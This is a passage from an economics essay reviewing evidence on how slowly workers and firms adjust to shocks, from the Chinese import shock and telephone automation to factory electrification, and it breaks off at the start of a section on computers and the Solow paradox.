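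The national total matters less for judging the speed of recovery, because the question is whether exposed places caught up with the rest. The national employment rate rose by only 0.19 points between 2001 and 2019, so a place that fell a full point behind the average ended with a lower rate than it started with, rather than just improving more slowly. Autor and colleagues also found little sign that effects spreading between zones distorted the comparison when they accounted for shocks to other zones, weighted by their size and distance.

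Another objection is that consumers gained from cheap imports. They did, including those in the exposed zones. Whether the gain outweighed the loss of income there depends on its size, and estimates differ widely. The trade models that Autor and colleagues consider put the average gain at 0.22 per cent of income or less. A direct study of prices by Jaravel and Sager implies that prices fell by about 1.25 per cent. The table shows how many zones would have lost on balance under different assumptions.

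| Assumed gain to every zone | Zones that lost on balance | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

Critics are right that the shock probably left most Americans slightly better off, though even by the largest estimate of the gains, dozens of places ended up worse off. But lower prices do not make anyone adjust faster. They save laid-off workers a little money but do not help them find new jobs.

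Critics also point to jobs that trade created in exporting industries and in services. Exports to China were too small to make much difference. Between 2000 and 2012, annual American imports of manufactured goods from China grew by $292 billion, while exports to China grew by $71 billion. The economists had also found similar effects in earlier work when they used imports minus exports. American exports to the whole world did support manufacturing jobs, but not necessarily in the places that had lost jobs.

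The critics have a stronger case on services. Bloom and colleagues found that exposed zones gained jobs outside manufacturing, while the 2021 paper found no such gain. The linked records then showed a large gain, though most of it came after 2010. Later work by Bloom and colleagues, which Autor and colleagues discuss, found that about 40 per cent of the shift of jobs from manufacturing to other sectors happened within the same firms. A company might adapt well by closing a factory in one region and hiring designers and managers in another, while the factory's workers do not adapt at all.

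The Great Recession is harder to rule out as an explanation. It began in December 2007, in the middle of the shock, and tended to hit the same places (the correlation between exposure to the two was 0.48). It cannot explain most of the lost factory jobs, because the effect on manufacturing had reached about 80 per cent of its 2019 size by 2007. But it could explain some of the slow recovery, because exposed zones were also recovering from the recession in the years after 2010, when they should have been recovering from the imports.

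However, the places that the recession hit hardest recovered faster than those that Chinese imports hit hardest. By 2016, the recession's effect on local employment rates had shrunk by more than two-thirds, although it had partly grown back by 2019. In the 2021 study, the effect of Chinese imports on employment rates was still growing in 2016.

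## Worker adjustment after other shocks

Economists expected little lasting harm from Chinese imports partly because American states had usually recovered quickly from earlier job losses. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) examined forty years of booms and slumps across the states, after unemployment in Massachusetts had risen from 3.2 per cent in 1987 to 9.0 per cent in 1991. They found that unemployment typically returned to normal within five to seven years. It fell because workers left the state, not because the lost jobs came back.

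### American states before 1990

Blanchard and Katz compared each state with the national average on three measures: employment growth, the share of the labour force with a job, and the share of working-age people in the labour force. To trace what usually followed a change in employers' demand for workers, they estimated how the three measures had moved together from 1978 to 1990, and treated any unexpected change in employment during a year as a change in that demand.

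Suppose a state unexpectedly loses 100 jobs. In the first year, about 30 more people are unemployed, 5 have stopped looking for work, and the state has 65 fewer people because some have left or have not moved in. Employment keeps falling for about four years, then recovers a little and settles about 130 jobs lower. Within five to seven years, migration accounts for the whole loss.

Blanchard and Katz did not count migrants but inferred the figure of 65 by attributing to migration the job losses that the other two measures left unexplained. When they took employment from household surveys instead of employers' records, the figure fell to 40, though the two sets of estimates were similar within several years of the shock.

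In their simplest estimate, 29 per cent of a rise in unemployment remained after four years and 4 per cent after nine, which implies a $\tau$ of about three years under the partial-adjustment rule. The employment rate in places exposed to Chinese imports had a $\tau$ of about 25 years. The two measures differ, since unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work. But in the older data, labour-force participation recovered within seven years, so people leaving the labour force cannot explain the fall in unemployment.

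Wages fell too, and took about ten years to return to normal. Cheaper labour attracted some employers, but not enough to replace the lost jobs. House prices also fell, which preserved much of workers' purchasing power, so Blanchard and Katz think workers left mainly because of unemployment.

A state's recovery is weak evidence about what happened to the people who lost the jobs. Blanchard and Katz did not follow the workers who left, and they point out that some of those who stayed may have retired early. Those early retirements would no longer lower the participation rate seven years later if the same people would have retired by then anyway.

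Migration now does less to offset local job losses. People have become less likely to leave states that are doing badly, and after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the population loss in hard-hit areas came entirely from fewer people moving in. The drop in arrivals helps a place's employment rate but not a laid-off worker who stays, and it was too small to restore the rate. A typical local loss in the Great Recession, about 5 per cent of jobs, left the employment rate 1 to 2 percentage points lower seven to nine years after the recession ended. Economists still disagree about how far the older pattern has broken down, since some estimates that extend Blanchard and Katz's method to later years show population responding more slowly but still a full recovery.

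### Brazil's growing losses

In the early 1990s, Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent. The cuts varied by industry, so they affected some regions far more than others. Rio de Janeiro, with its clothing and food-processing factories, lost much of its protection, while the farming area of Mata Grande gained a little.

In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used these differences to compare regions, much as Autor and colleagues compared commuting zones. In regions with larger tariff cuts, employment and earnings in formal jobs (those registered with the authorities) fell behind those elsewhere for many years. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10.

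Economists had generally expected such losses to fade instead, as workers changed industries, retired or died, according to *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021), a study of South Africa.

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's explanation is that employers, like workers, adjusted slowly. A company can't move a factory immediately after a tariff falls, but it can stop replacing worn-out machines and build its next plant elsewhere. The region then has a little less equipment each year, and employers there need fewer workers. Firms also benefit from having suppliers, customers and other employers nearby, so every closure makes the region less attractive to the firms that remain. According to the Upjohn Institute's *When economies do not adjust the way economists expect*, companies became less likely to create jobs in the affected areas and more likely to leave them. The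 comparison accounts for the commodity boom of the 2000s and the devaluations of Brazil's currency.

The partial-adjustment rule cannot produce this pattern, because under that rule the gap can only shrink after a single jump in the target. In Brazil the gap widened because firms cut back slowly, which kept reducing the demand for labour long after the tariff cuts were over. Workers who could not or would not leave faced two decades of decline instead of one bad year, even though people often assume that slow change in firms is easier on workers because they have longer to prepare.

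In an earlier version of the research, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the share of people without jobs at first rose strongly in the harder-hit regions, but many of these people eventually found informal work, outside the registered sector. The size of the working-age population did not respond to the shock. The regions therefore regained much of their employment, but not the formal jobs they had lost.

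### Germany and the cost of losing a job

Germany faced new competition from both China and Eastern Europe. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum found that trade with the two made German workers' jobs more secure on balance, because it also brought new opportunities to export. But the benefit to German regions came almost entirely from trade with nearby Eastern Europe, so Germany's experience does not show that a country can absorb Chinese imports without hardship.

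The same economists later followed 2.4 million manufacturing workers in *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany* (2021). They report that export growth increased earnings about equally through raises in existing jobs and moves to better employers in the same industry. Highly skilled workers gained most. Import competition mainly hurt low-skilled workers, especially those whose experience was useful only in their own industry, and it did lasting damage to the earnings of people caught in mass layoffs.

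Workers can suffer such damage without foreign competition. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms, and found that their long-term losses averaged 25 per cent of annual earnings. Their pay began to fall behind before they left. The losses occurred in many industries and were substantial even for people who found work at similar firms, so a lack of suitable employers cannot be the whole explanation.

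Earnings losses in Pennsylvania were unusually large. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, found that workers in Connecticut lost more than 30 per cent of their earnings at first and as much as 15 per cent six years after a mass layoff. Couch and Placzek attribute the larger losses in Pennsylvania to its high proportion of workers claiming unemployment insurance, since the losses were concentrated among claimants in both states. If workers recover half the initial loss in six years, $\tau$ is about nine years, three times the value for state unemployment in Blanchard and Katz.

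In Washington State, workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession were still earning 16 per cent less than comparable workers five years later. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) found in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses* that the main cause was a drop in hourly pay, which recovered slowly. They attribute only 17 per cent of the loss to leaving an employer that paid everyone well. Most of these people had found work again, so they would have counted as recovered if judged by employment alone.

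### The telephone operators

The automation of telephone operation is a closer precedent for machines taking over jobs than trade shocks are. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators in more than half of the American network with mechanical switches, which let customers dial their own calls.

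Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) note in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, but AT&T did not begin adopting it until the late 1910s and took nearly sixty years to finish. In any one smaller city, however, the change usually came overnight, so the slow spread across the country consisted of hundreds of sudden local shocks.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the timing of these shocks to measure their effects. They searched company archives and thousands of newspaper articles for the date each city switched to dialling. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so they controlled for population. Much of the remaining variation seems to have been accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while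 Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The study focuses on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, because AT&T hired few others. About 2 per cent of this group's jobs disappeared. Because many women worked as operators only briefly, the loss may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the group.

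To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Many had changed their surnames when they married, so the economists matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They then compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

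Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than their counterparts in other cities. Women over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. That drop accounts for more than half of the operator jobs their age group lost. Former operators of all ages who were still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have held. Some of the older women had moved away.

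The telephone company asked local businesses to look for openings for operators who had lost their jobs. In a government survey of 78 of these operators, 18 were back with the company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries, but many of them had spent time unemployed and then taken lower pay.

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators was 1.5 percentage points lower, while the share in secretarial jobs was 0.5 points higher and in restaurants 0.8 points higher. Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to take it.

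Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers may already have wanted such workers but had been unable to compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper or faster telephone service cannot explain the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its rates after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

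The estimated effect on employment for later cohorts is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall as large as the whole loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10 per cent significance level, while economists usually require 5 per cent. They also cannot rule out a change in wages of up to 10 per cent in either direction. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes a full recovery more believable, because it shows where most of the women went.

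### Why some transitions wait for a new generation

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) offers a general explanation, which is that whether older workers adjust depends on how much the growing occupations resemble the ones people already have.

They compare two periods in the United States: the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900, and the spread of computing and communications technology after 1980. For each period, they rank occupations by the share of their employment in the industries that used the new technology most, then measure whether the higher-ranked occupations grew faster. The data cover men aged 16 to 64.

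| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Computing, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Grew quickly from the start | Grew noticeably only after 2000 |
| Relative wages | Changed little | Rose quickly in the 1980s, later fell back |
| Workers aged 30 to 64 | Moved into the exposed occupations | Hardly moved |
| Extra response of workers under 30 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

Wages in computing-intensive occupations rose long before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted more of these workers and could not find them. If computers had simply spread slowly, wages and employment should both have risen slowly.

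To measure how similar two occupations are, Adão and colleagues describe each by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The distance between occupations $o$ and $o'$ is

$$D_{o,o'} = \sum_v x_{o,v}\,\log\frac{x_{o,v}}{x_{o',v}}$$

where $x_{o,v}$ is how intensively occupation $o$ uses task $v$. The distance is zero if the mixes are identical. The occupations that gained from computing were much further from the rest of the economy than those that had gained from the earlier manufacturing technologies. A farm labourer in 1900 could learn factory work more easily than a machinist in 1980 could become a scientist or a manager.

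Their model turns this into a prediction about speed. In simplified notation, each generation of workers responds to a new technology as follows:

$$\Delta\log \ell_{g,t} = \eta\,\Delta\log w_t + \psi\,\Delta\log q_g$$

Here $\ell_{g,t}$ is how much of generation $g$'s labour is in the growing occupations at time $t$, relative to other occupations, and $w_t$ is the relative wage there. The term $q_g$ is the value of the relative wages that the generation expects over its career when it chooses its skills. People who were already working when the technology arrived had chosen their skills earlier, so for them the last term is zero. They can respond only through $\eta$, which is small when their skills transfer poorly.

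If $\eta$ is zero, existing workers don't move, so employment adjusts only as new workers enter. In the model, new workers replace 1/36 of the workforce each year, roughly as if people worked from 29 to 65. The share of workers who started after the technology arrived is $1 - e^{-t/36}$ after $t$ years, which is 24 per cent after 10 years, half after 25 and 90 per cent after 83. Employment adjusts slightly faster than that share grows, because wages are highest at the beginning and the first new workers respond most strongly. If $\eta$ is very large, people of all ages move at once and wages hardly rise.

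When $\eta$ is zero, the model closely matches the computing period, and people already working in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the eventual adjustment. When $\eta$ is very large and nothing else changes, the model matches the manufacturing period, and they would miss almost none of it. Poorly transferable skills also reduce the technology's benefit, because the gains arrive later and go mostly to people who were not yet working. Raising $\eta$ from zero to 3 would remove a third of the loss from slow adjustment.

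The evidence that generations differ is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Younger workers also led the move into computing-intensive occupations in all 17 developed countries that Adão and colleagues examined. But to measure tasks in 1900, they had to use ratings from the late twentieth century, assuming that the ranking of occupations had not changed much. Their model also fits both periods only if $\eta$ differs greatly between them, and they acknowledge that they have not shown task distance accounts for all of that difference.

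### What the quick recoveries had in common

| Case | Size of the shock | Transfer of skills | Growing employers within reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states before 1990 | Usually small, and specific to one state | Not measured | In other states | Unemployment normal in 5 to 7 years |
| Brazilian regions | Average tariff more than halved | Not measured | Few, as firms were leaving | Earnings gap still wider after 20 years |
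| German manufacturing | Large, but with new exports | Poor for low-skilled specialists | Exporters, often in the same industry | Gains for many, lasting losses after mass layoffs |
| Women entering work after dialling | About 2% of their group's jobs | Good | Offices and restaurants | No detectable fall in employment |
| Existing operators | Most local operator jobs | Worse for older women | The same offices and restaurants | Worse jobs or no work 10 years later |

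Adjustment seems to require growing employers, but they were not enough for existing operators, who did worse than younger women in the same cities with the same offices hiring. Skills are one likely reason, though employers may also have preferred younger women, and experienced operators had more seniority and pay to lose.

The effect of a shock's size is harder to judge, because the largest shocks tended to occur where other work was scarce. In a factory town like Hickory, even a moderate loss of manufacturing jobs was large compared with the rest of the local economy. The loss of two per cent of young women's jobs was small enough for a few new typing pools and lunch counters to absorb.

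### If many occupations shrink at once

Almost all of this evidence compares people or places that a shock affected with others that it affected less. Blanchard and Katz measured every state against the national average, so a slump that hit all states equally would not appear in their results. States recovered mainly because workers left, and in such a slump those workers would have nowhere better to go.

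The telephone study has the most direct evidence on what happens when other employers are struggling too. In the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Great Depression, employment among young women did fall after the switch to dialling, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. Employment also held up less well in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men and had little office work to offer. By 1940 only 332 of nearly 3,000 cities had switched. If AT&T had converted them all in one year, and other companies had automated typing at the same time, the young women who became secretaries would have had to find some other kind of work.

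Mechanical switching replaced operators without making the rest of the economy much more productive. Workers might fare better with a technology that affected many occupations, since Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that general-purpose technologies could raise incomes and lead to new kinds of work. However, they found no sign that young women did better after mechanical switching arrived in cities with more favourable technological conditions.

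New work would still require people able to do it. Suppose a fifth of all jobs disappeared and an equal number appeared in unfamiliar occupations that only new workers could enter. At the rate at which new workers replace existing ones in Adão and colleagues' model, filling those jobs would take eight years even if every new worker took one, and the people who had lost their jobs would still be out of work.

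## The electrification of factories

Adão and colleagues found that American workers of all ages moved readily into the growing manufacturing occupations after 1900. Factories seem to have changed more slowly. Companies began selling electricity from central power stations in 1881 and 1882, but manufacturing productivity did not start rising rapidly until about 1920.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). David argued that electricity raised productivity only after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around it, and that computers might take just as long. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite the essay.

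Later research suggests that factories with access to cheap electricity became more productive within about ten years. Much of the forty-year delay may therefore have been the time cheap electricity took to reach other factories.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned steel or iron shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from these line shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The belts between floors ran through holes that let fires spread.

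Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For the next decade, most who bought motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off any group they were not using and design their buildings more freely. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power from one long shaft.

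*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts altogether. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and run cranes where the belts had been. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could be lighter and single-storey because they no longer had to support heavy shafting.

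Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of the total. Higher output mattered more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had electrified, and found that many were getting 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same workers, machines and floor space. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify and were speaking to engineers who favoured it, so their figures probably exaggerate the typical gain.

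Unit drive did not become the usual form of electric drive until after the First World War, which is surprising if the gains were anywhere near that large. Devine gives several reasons. Toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for unit drive. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest work, while machines in a group rarely all worked hard at once. Engineers disagreed about which system was better, and in 1926 one at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes.

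Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, manufacturers generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. In 1919, utilities supplied 57 per cent. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially.

### Thirty years from 10 to 90 per cent

Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the horsepower of American factory equipment from 1869 to 1962. Electric motors accounted for 4.8 per cent of the total in 1899 and 82.3 per cent in 1929. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent that passes through both points has a rate of spread of

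$$k = \frac{\ln\frac{0.823}{0.177} - \ln\frac{0.0484}{0.9516}}{1929 - 1899} = \frac{1.54 + 2.98}{30} \approx 0.15$$

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent therefore takes 4.39/0.15, or about 29 years, which is about twice as long as American households took to adopt a typical electrical product just after the Second World War. The curve reaches 10 per cent in 1904, 50 per cent in about 1919 and 90 per cent in 1933. The table compares the curve with the actual figures.

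| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% | 10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% |
| 1914 | 39% | 33% |
| 1919 | 55% | 51% |
| 1925 | 73% | 72% |
| 1929 | 82% | 82% |
| 1939 | 90% | 95% |

The electrified share was above the curve before 1929 and below it afterwards, and by 1962 it had fallen to 84 per cent. A ceiling of 90 per cent is therefore more realistic. With that ceiling, $k$ rises to about 0.17 and the rapid phase shortens to 25 years.

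Neither version includes the two decades between the first electrically driven machinery and the 10 per cent mark. The horsepower series also does not show how manufacturers used their motors. A motor that turned an old line shaft counts the same as an equally powerful set of motors on individual machines. The series may also overstate how much work electricity did in the later years, because unit drive required so much spare capacity.

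### The productivity surge of the 1920s

In the figures Devine uses, output per hour of work in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 5.6 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen by half since 1879, rose by half in the 1920s. Manufacturers were getting much more out of their buildings and machines, as one would expect if they were rearranging them.

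David and Wright point out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. They compare this pattern to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. If unrelated inventions had caused the surge, productivity should have risen quickly in a few industries and stayed flat in others. They also found that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

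But a broad surge need not have come from electricity. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that the main cause of the same pattern may have been America's tolerance for new firms and methods driving out old ones ("creative destruction"), rather than any particular technology.

David and Wright give a second cause. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States, but war and then legislation ended this. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also mentions the rise of large companies run by professional managers. In the early 1920s, Ford cut the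 time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by running its own mines and freight.

David and later economists estimate that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing *total factor productivity* (output relative to labour and capital combined). Economists cannot determine electrification's contribution from the national figures, because motors, wages and management all changed at about the same time.

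### Factories near cheap power

A better test would compare factories that could get cheap electricity early with similar factories that could not. Geography created this difference in the early twentieth century, because hydroelectric plants produced much cheaper electricity than most alternatives, but utilities could not yet send it far at a reasonable cost.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used access to hydropower to study 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. They counted an area as having access if a large hydroelectric plant stood within 70 kilometres of its centre in 1912. They found that plants farther away neither lowered the price factories paid for electricity nor increased the amount they used.

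Comparing areas near and far from hydropower would not be enough, since rivers also help with transport. Comparing industries would not be enough either, because those that used a lot of power may have been improving everywhere for other reasons. So Fiszbein and colleagues combined the two comparisons:

$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t\,(HP_i \times Prox_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

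Here $\Delta \log y_{ict}$ is the growth of productivity in industry $i$ and area $c$ between 1890 and year $t$. $HP_i$ is the industry's horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before factories had electrified, and $Prox_c$ is 1 if the area is near hydropower and 0 otherwise. The two $\theta$ terms remove anything that affected a whole industry or a whole area. The coefficient $\gamma_t$ measures whether power-intensive industries gained more productivity relative to other industries in areas near hydropower than they did elsewhere.

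Suppose that productivity near hydropower grows by 20 per cent in flour milling, which used a lot of power, and by 10 per cent in an industry that used little. Away from hydropower, the figures are 12 and 10 per cent. Flour milling's lead in growth is 10 points near hydropower and 2 points away from it, and the difference of 8 points is the method's estimate of the effect of cheap electricity.

By 1900, proximity to hydropower had raised output per worker by about 4 per cent in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use, relative to one at the 25th. The gain reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before electricity arrived.

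Firms near hydropower also reorganised within about ten years of getting electricity. Those in industries that used a lot of power came to use more capital per worker. Skilled craftsmen became a smaller share of their workforce and less-skilled production workers a larger share, and the variety of occupations grew. David's account implies changes of this kind, but only after a much longer delay.

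### Why the national curve was still slow

Fiszbein and colleagues reproduce the older finding with their own data. When they compare industries across the whole country and ignore location, industries that used a lot of power show no significant gain in productivity until 1930. The gains appear late in the national figures because most factories did not have cheap power.

Suppose cheap electricity raises a factory's productivity by 10 per cent within five years, and a fifth of factories can get it. National productivity then rises by only 2 per cent. If the rest gain access gradually over the next thirty years, national productivity will rise slowly throughout that period, even though each factory adjusts within five years of getting access.

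Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to electrifying factories was the price or absence of electricity, rather than the difficulty of reorganising production. They also found that one in ten manufacturing patents mentioned electricity by 1895, so inventors were working on electrical applications well before the 1920s. Most of the printing industry's power was electric by 1900.

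A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, shows how fast a company could move when it had good reason to. The mill stood near a river, but its owners could not find a practical way to carry the water's power to the machinery mechanically. In 1893 they accepted General Electric's bid for seventeen large motors, although it was the highest they received. General Electric had never built alternating-current motors nearly as powerful, and designed these for the mill. The mill was running on them by 1894.

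One mill's experience shows that a customer with a strong need could get the missing inventions made, though it can't show what most firms could have done. Most manufacturers already had steam engines that worked well. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, notes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was established, so it had to do something steam could not easily do.

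### How well the challenge holds up

The evidence that cheap power raised productivity by 1920 is stronger than the evidence that it had done so by 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues' main measure uses a 1912 map of hydropower plants, so an area can count as having hydropower in 1900 because of a plant that opened later. When they use only plants that existed in 1900, the estimates become much less precise, though a gain still appears by 1920.

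The sample consists of large urban counties and covers between a third and a half of American manufacturing. City firms probably had easier access to engineers, suppliers and lenders than rural firms did, and may have adapted faster. Other parts of the economy were certainly slower. Only about a tenth of farms had electricity by 1930, a gap that a federal programme later helped to close.

Cheap energy may also explain part of the gain, because a company that pays less for power can run more machines without reorganising. Fiszbein and colleagues accept that this may account for much of the effect. Their result holds when they measure the total value of output or leave energy costs out, so smaller energy bills alone do not explain it. But if the gain came mainly from running more machines, its speed is weak evidence of how fast firms can reorganise.

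The changes in the workforce are better evidence of reorganisation, though they have limits too. Fiszbein and colleagues have no occupational figures for 1890, so they compare levels in later years rather than changes from before electrification. They also cannot see what happened on the factory floor. A firm could replace craftsmen with machine hands and still have its machines in rows under a line shaft. Their evidence that one kind of reorganisation came quickly is therefore compatible with Devine's evidence that the redesign of factories around unit drive came late.

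The productivity gains were also uneven. In industries with large firms in 1890, output per worker rose early and sharply. Where firms were small, output and employment grew, but output per worker did not change significantly until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues think that large firms faced less competition and responded to cheaper power by widening their profit margins. Because the researchers measure output in dollars, some of the apparent productivity gain could reflect higher prices.

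### Cotton mills in North Carolina

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) avoids some of these problems by following individual factories. The census office's records for individual factories from this period no longer exist, but North Carolina's labour department published annual reports that named each factory and its source of power. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 per cent.

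Electrified mills might have been more productive simply because better managers ran them. Damron therefore compared each mill before and after it electrified, and set the change against the change at mills that did not switch in those years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 per cent and total factor productivity by about 9 per cent, though the true gain in output per worker could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. The gain is still well short of what Crocker's manufacturers reported.

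Mills that electrified installed more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. The reports do not describe how mills arranged their floors, but Damron infers by elimination that most of the gain came from rearranging the machines.

The output figures run from 1912 to 1926, so the gain must have appeared within fourteen years of a mill's switch, and probably sooner. This supports Fiszbein and colleagues on speed. However, these mills electrified after suppliers had improved the motors and engineers had gained decades of experience, so a mill that switched in 1895 might have needed longer.

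Damron also found support for David's view that old factories held electricity back. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced barely more. Because this compares different mills, the gap may partly reflect how well their owners ran them. But the pattern of adoption also supports David's view. After 1915, nearly all new mills started with electricity, while many older ones kept their existing equipment. Of the 19 mills that opened after 1919 without electricity, three had taken over an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified.

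Older mills that used steam were more likely to switch to electricity than those that used water power, which cost little once the wheel was in place. In other industries, corporations electrified more often than individual owners did, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. Access to cheap power in North Carolina may therefore have been even more local than Fiszbein and colleagues assume for the country as a whole.

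### Waiting for a technology and being slow to use it

A technology can spread slowly because it is not yet worth using, or because people take a long time to learn to use it well. In the partial-adjustment rule, the target $T$ rises slowly if firms are waiting for electricity to become cheap and reliable, while the time constant $\tau$ is large if electricity is already worth having but firms struggle to reorganise around it. Either would produce a slow national curve, so we cannot tell which it was from the 29 years between 10 and 90 per cent.

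Fiszbein and colleagues' study is useful because hydropower raised the target early in some places. Suppose cheap power had reached all those places at once in 1895. A gain of 4 per cent by 1900, on the way to a lasting 11 per cent, would imply a $\tau$ of about 11 years, and firms would have made nine-tenths of the adjustment by 1920. That is quick compared with the recovery of towns hit by Chinese imports, but it still takes 25 years. The true $\tau$ was probably shorter, because many hydroelectric plants opened well after 1895 and the firms near them started adjusting later.

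Old equipment complicates the distinction, because a technology can be worth using in a new factory before it is worth installing in an old one. Suppose a steam system costs $10,000 a year, with $6,000 for the engine and shafts and $4,000 for coal and upkeep, while an electric system costs $8,000 a year in all. A company building a new factory saves $2,000 a year with electricity. A company that already has the steam system cannot get back what it spent on the engine and shafts, so switching would mean paying $8,000 a year to save $4,000, and it does better to wait until the engine wears out.

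That company is neither ignorant nor badly run, even though it switches late. One Maine shoe factory kept turning its line shafts with an electric motor until 1962. But if electricity also sped up production enough to earn the company an extra $5,000 a year, it would be worth scrapping the steam engine at once. Damron's estimates suggest that gains of this sort were often substantial, which makes it harder to attribute all of the delay to old equipment.

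The table sorts the main causes of delay by kind.

| Cause of delay | Evidence | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity was expensive or unavailable | Earlier gains near hydropower | Waiting |
| Toolmakers built machines for belts | Few lathes adapted for unit drive by 1904 | Waiting |
| Steam and water systems still worked | New mills chose electricity before old ones did | Waiting, in old factories only |
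| Owners lacked money to invest | Corporations electrified more often | Neither, since some owners wanted electricity but could not pay for it |
| Managers and engineers were still learning | Dispute over group and unit drive until 1926 | Slow use |

Most of the evidence suggests that factories were slow to electrify because firms were waiting for electricity to become cheap and useful to them. A technology that was cheap and useful everywhere from the start would avoid much of that delay, and firms might then need ten or fifteen years instead of forty. They would still have to learn how to reorganise around it. The history of electricity gives only a rough idea of how long that takes, because firms were learning while they waited.

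## Computers inside firms

When Paul David compared computers with dynamos, American companies had been buying computers for decades with little apparent effect on productivity. The economist Robert Solow had written in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the *Solow paradox*.

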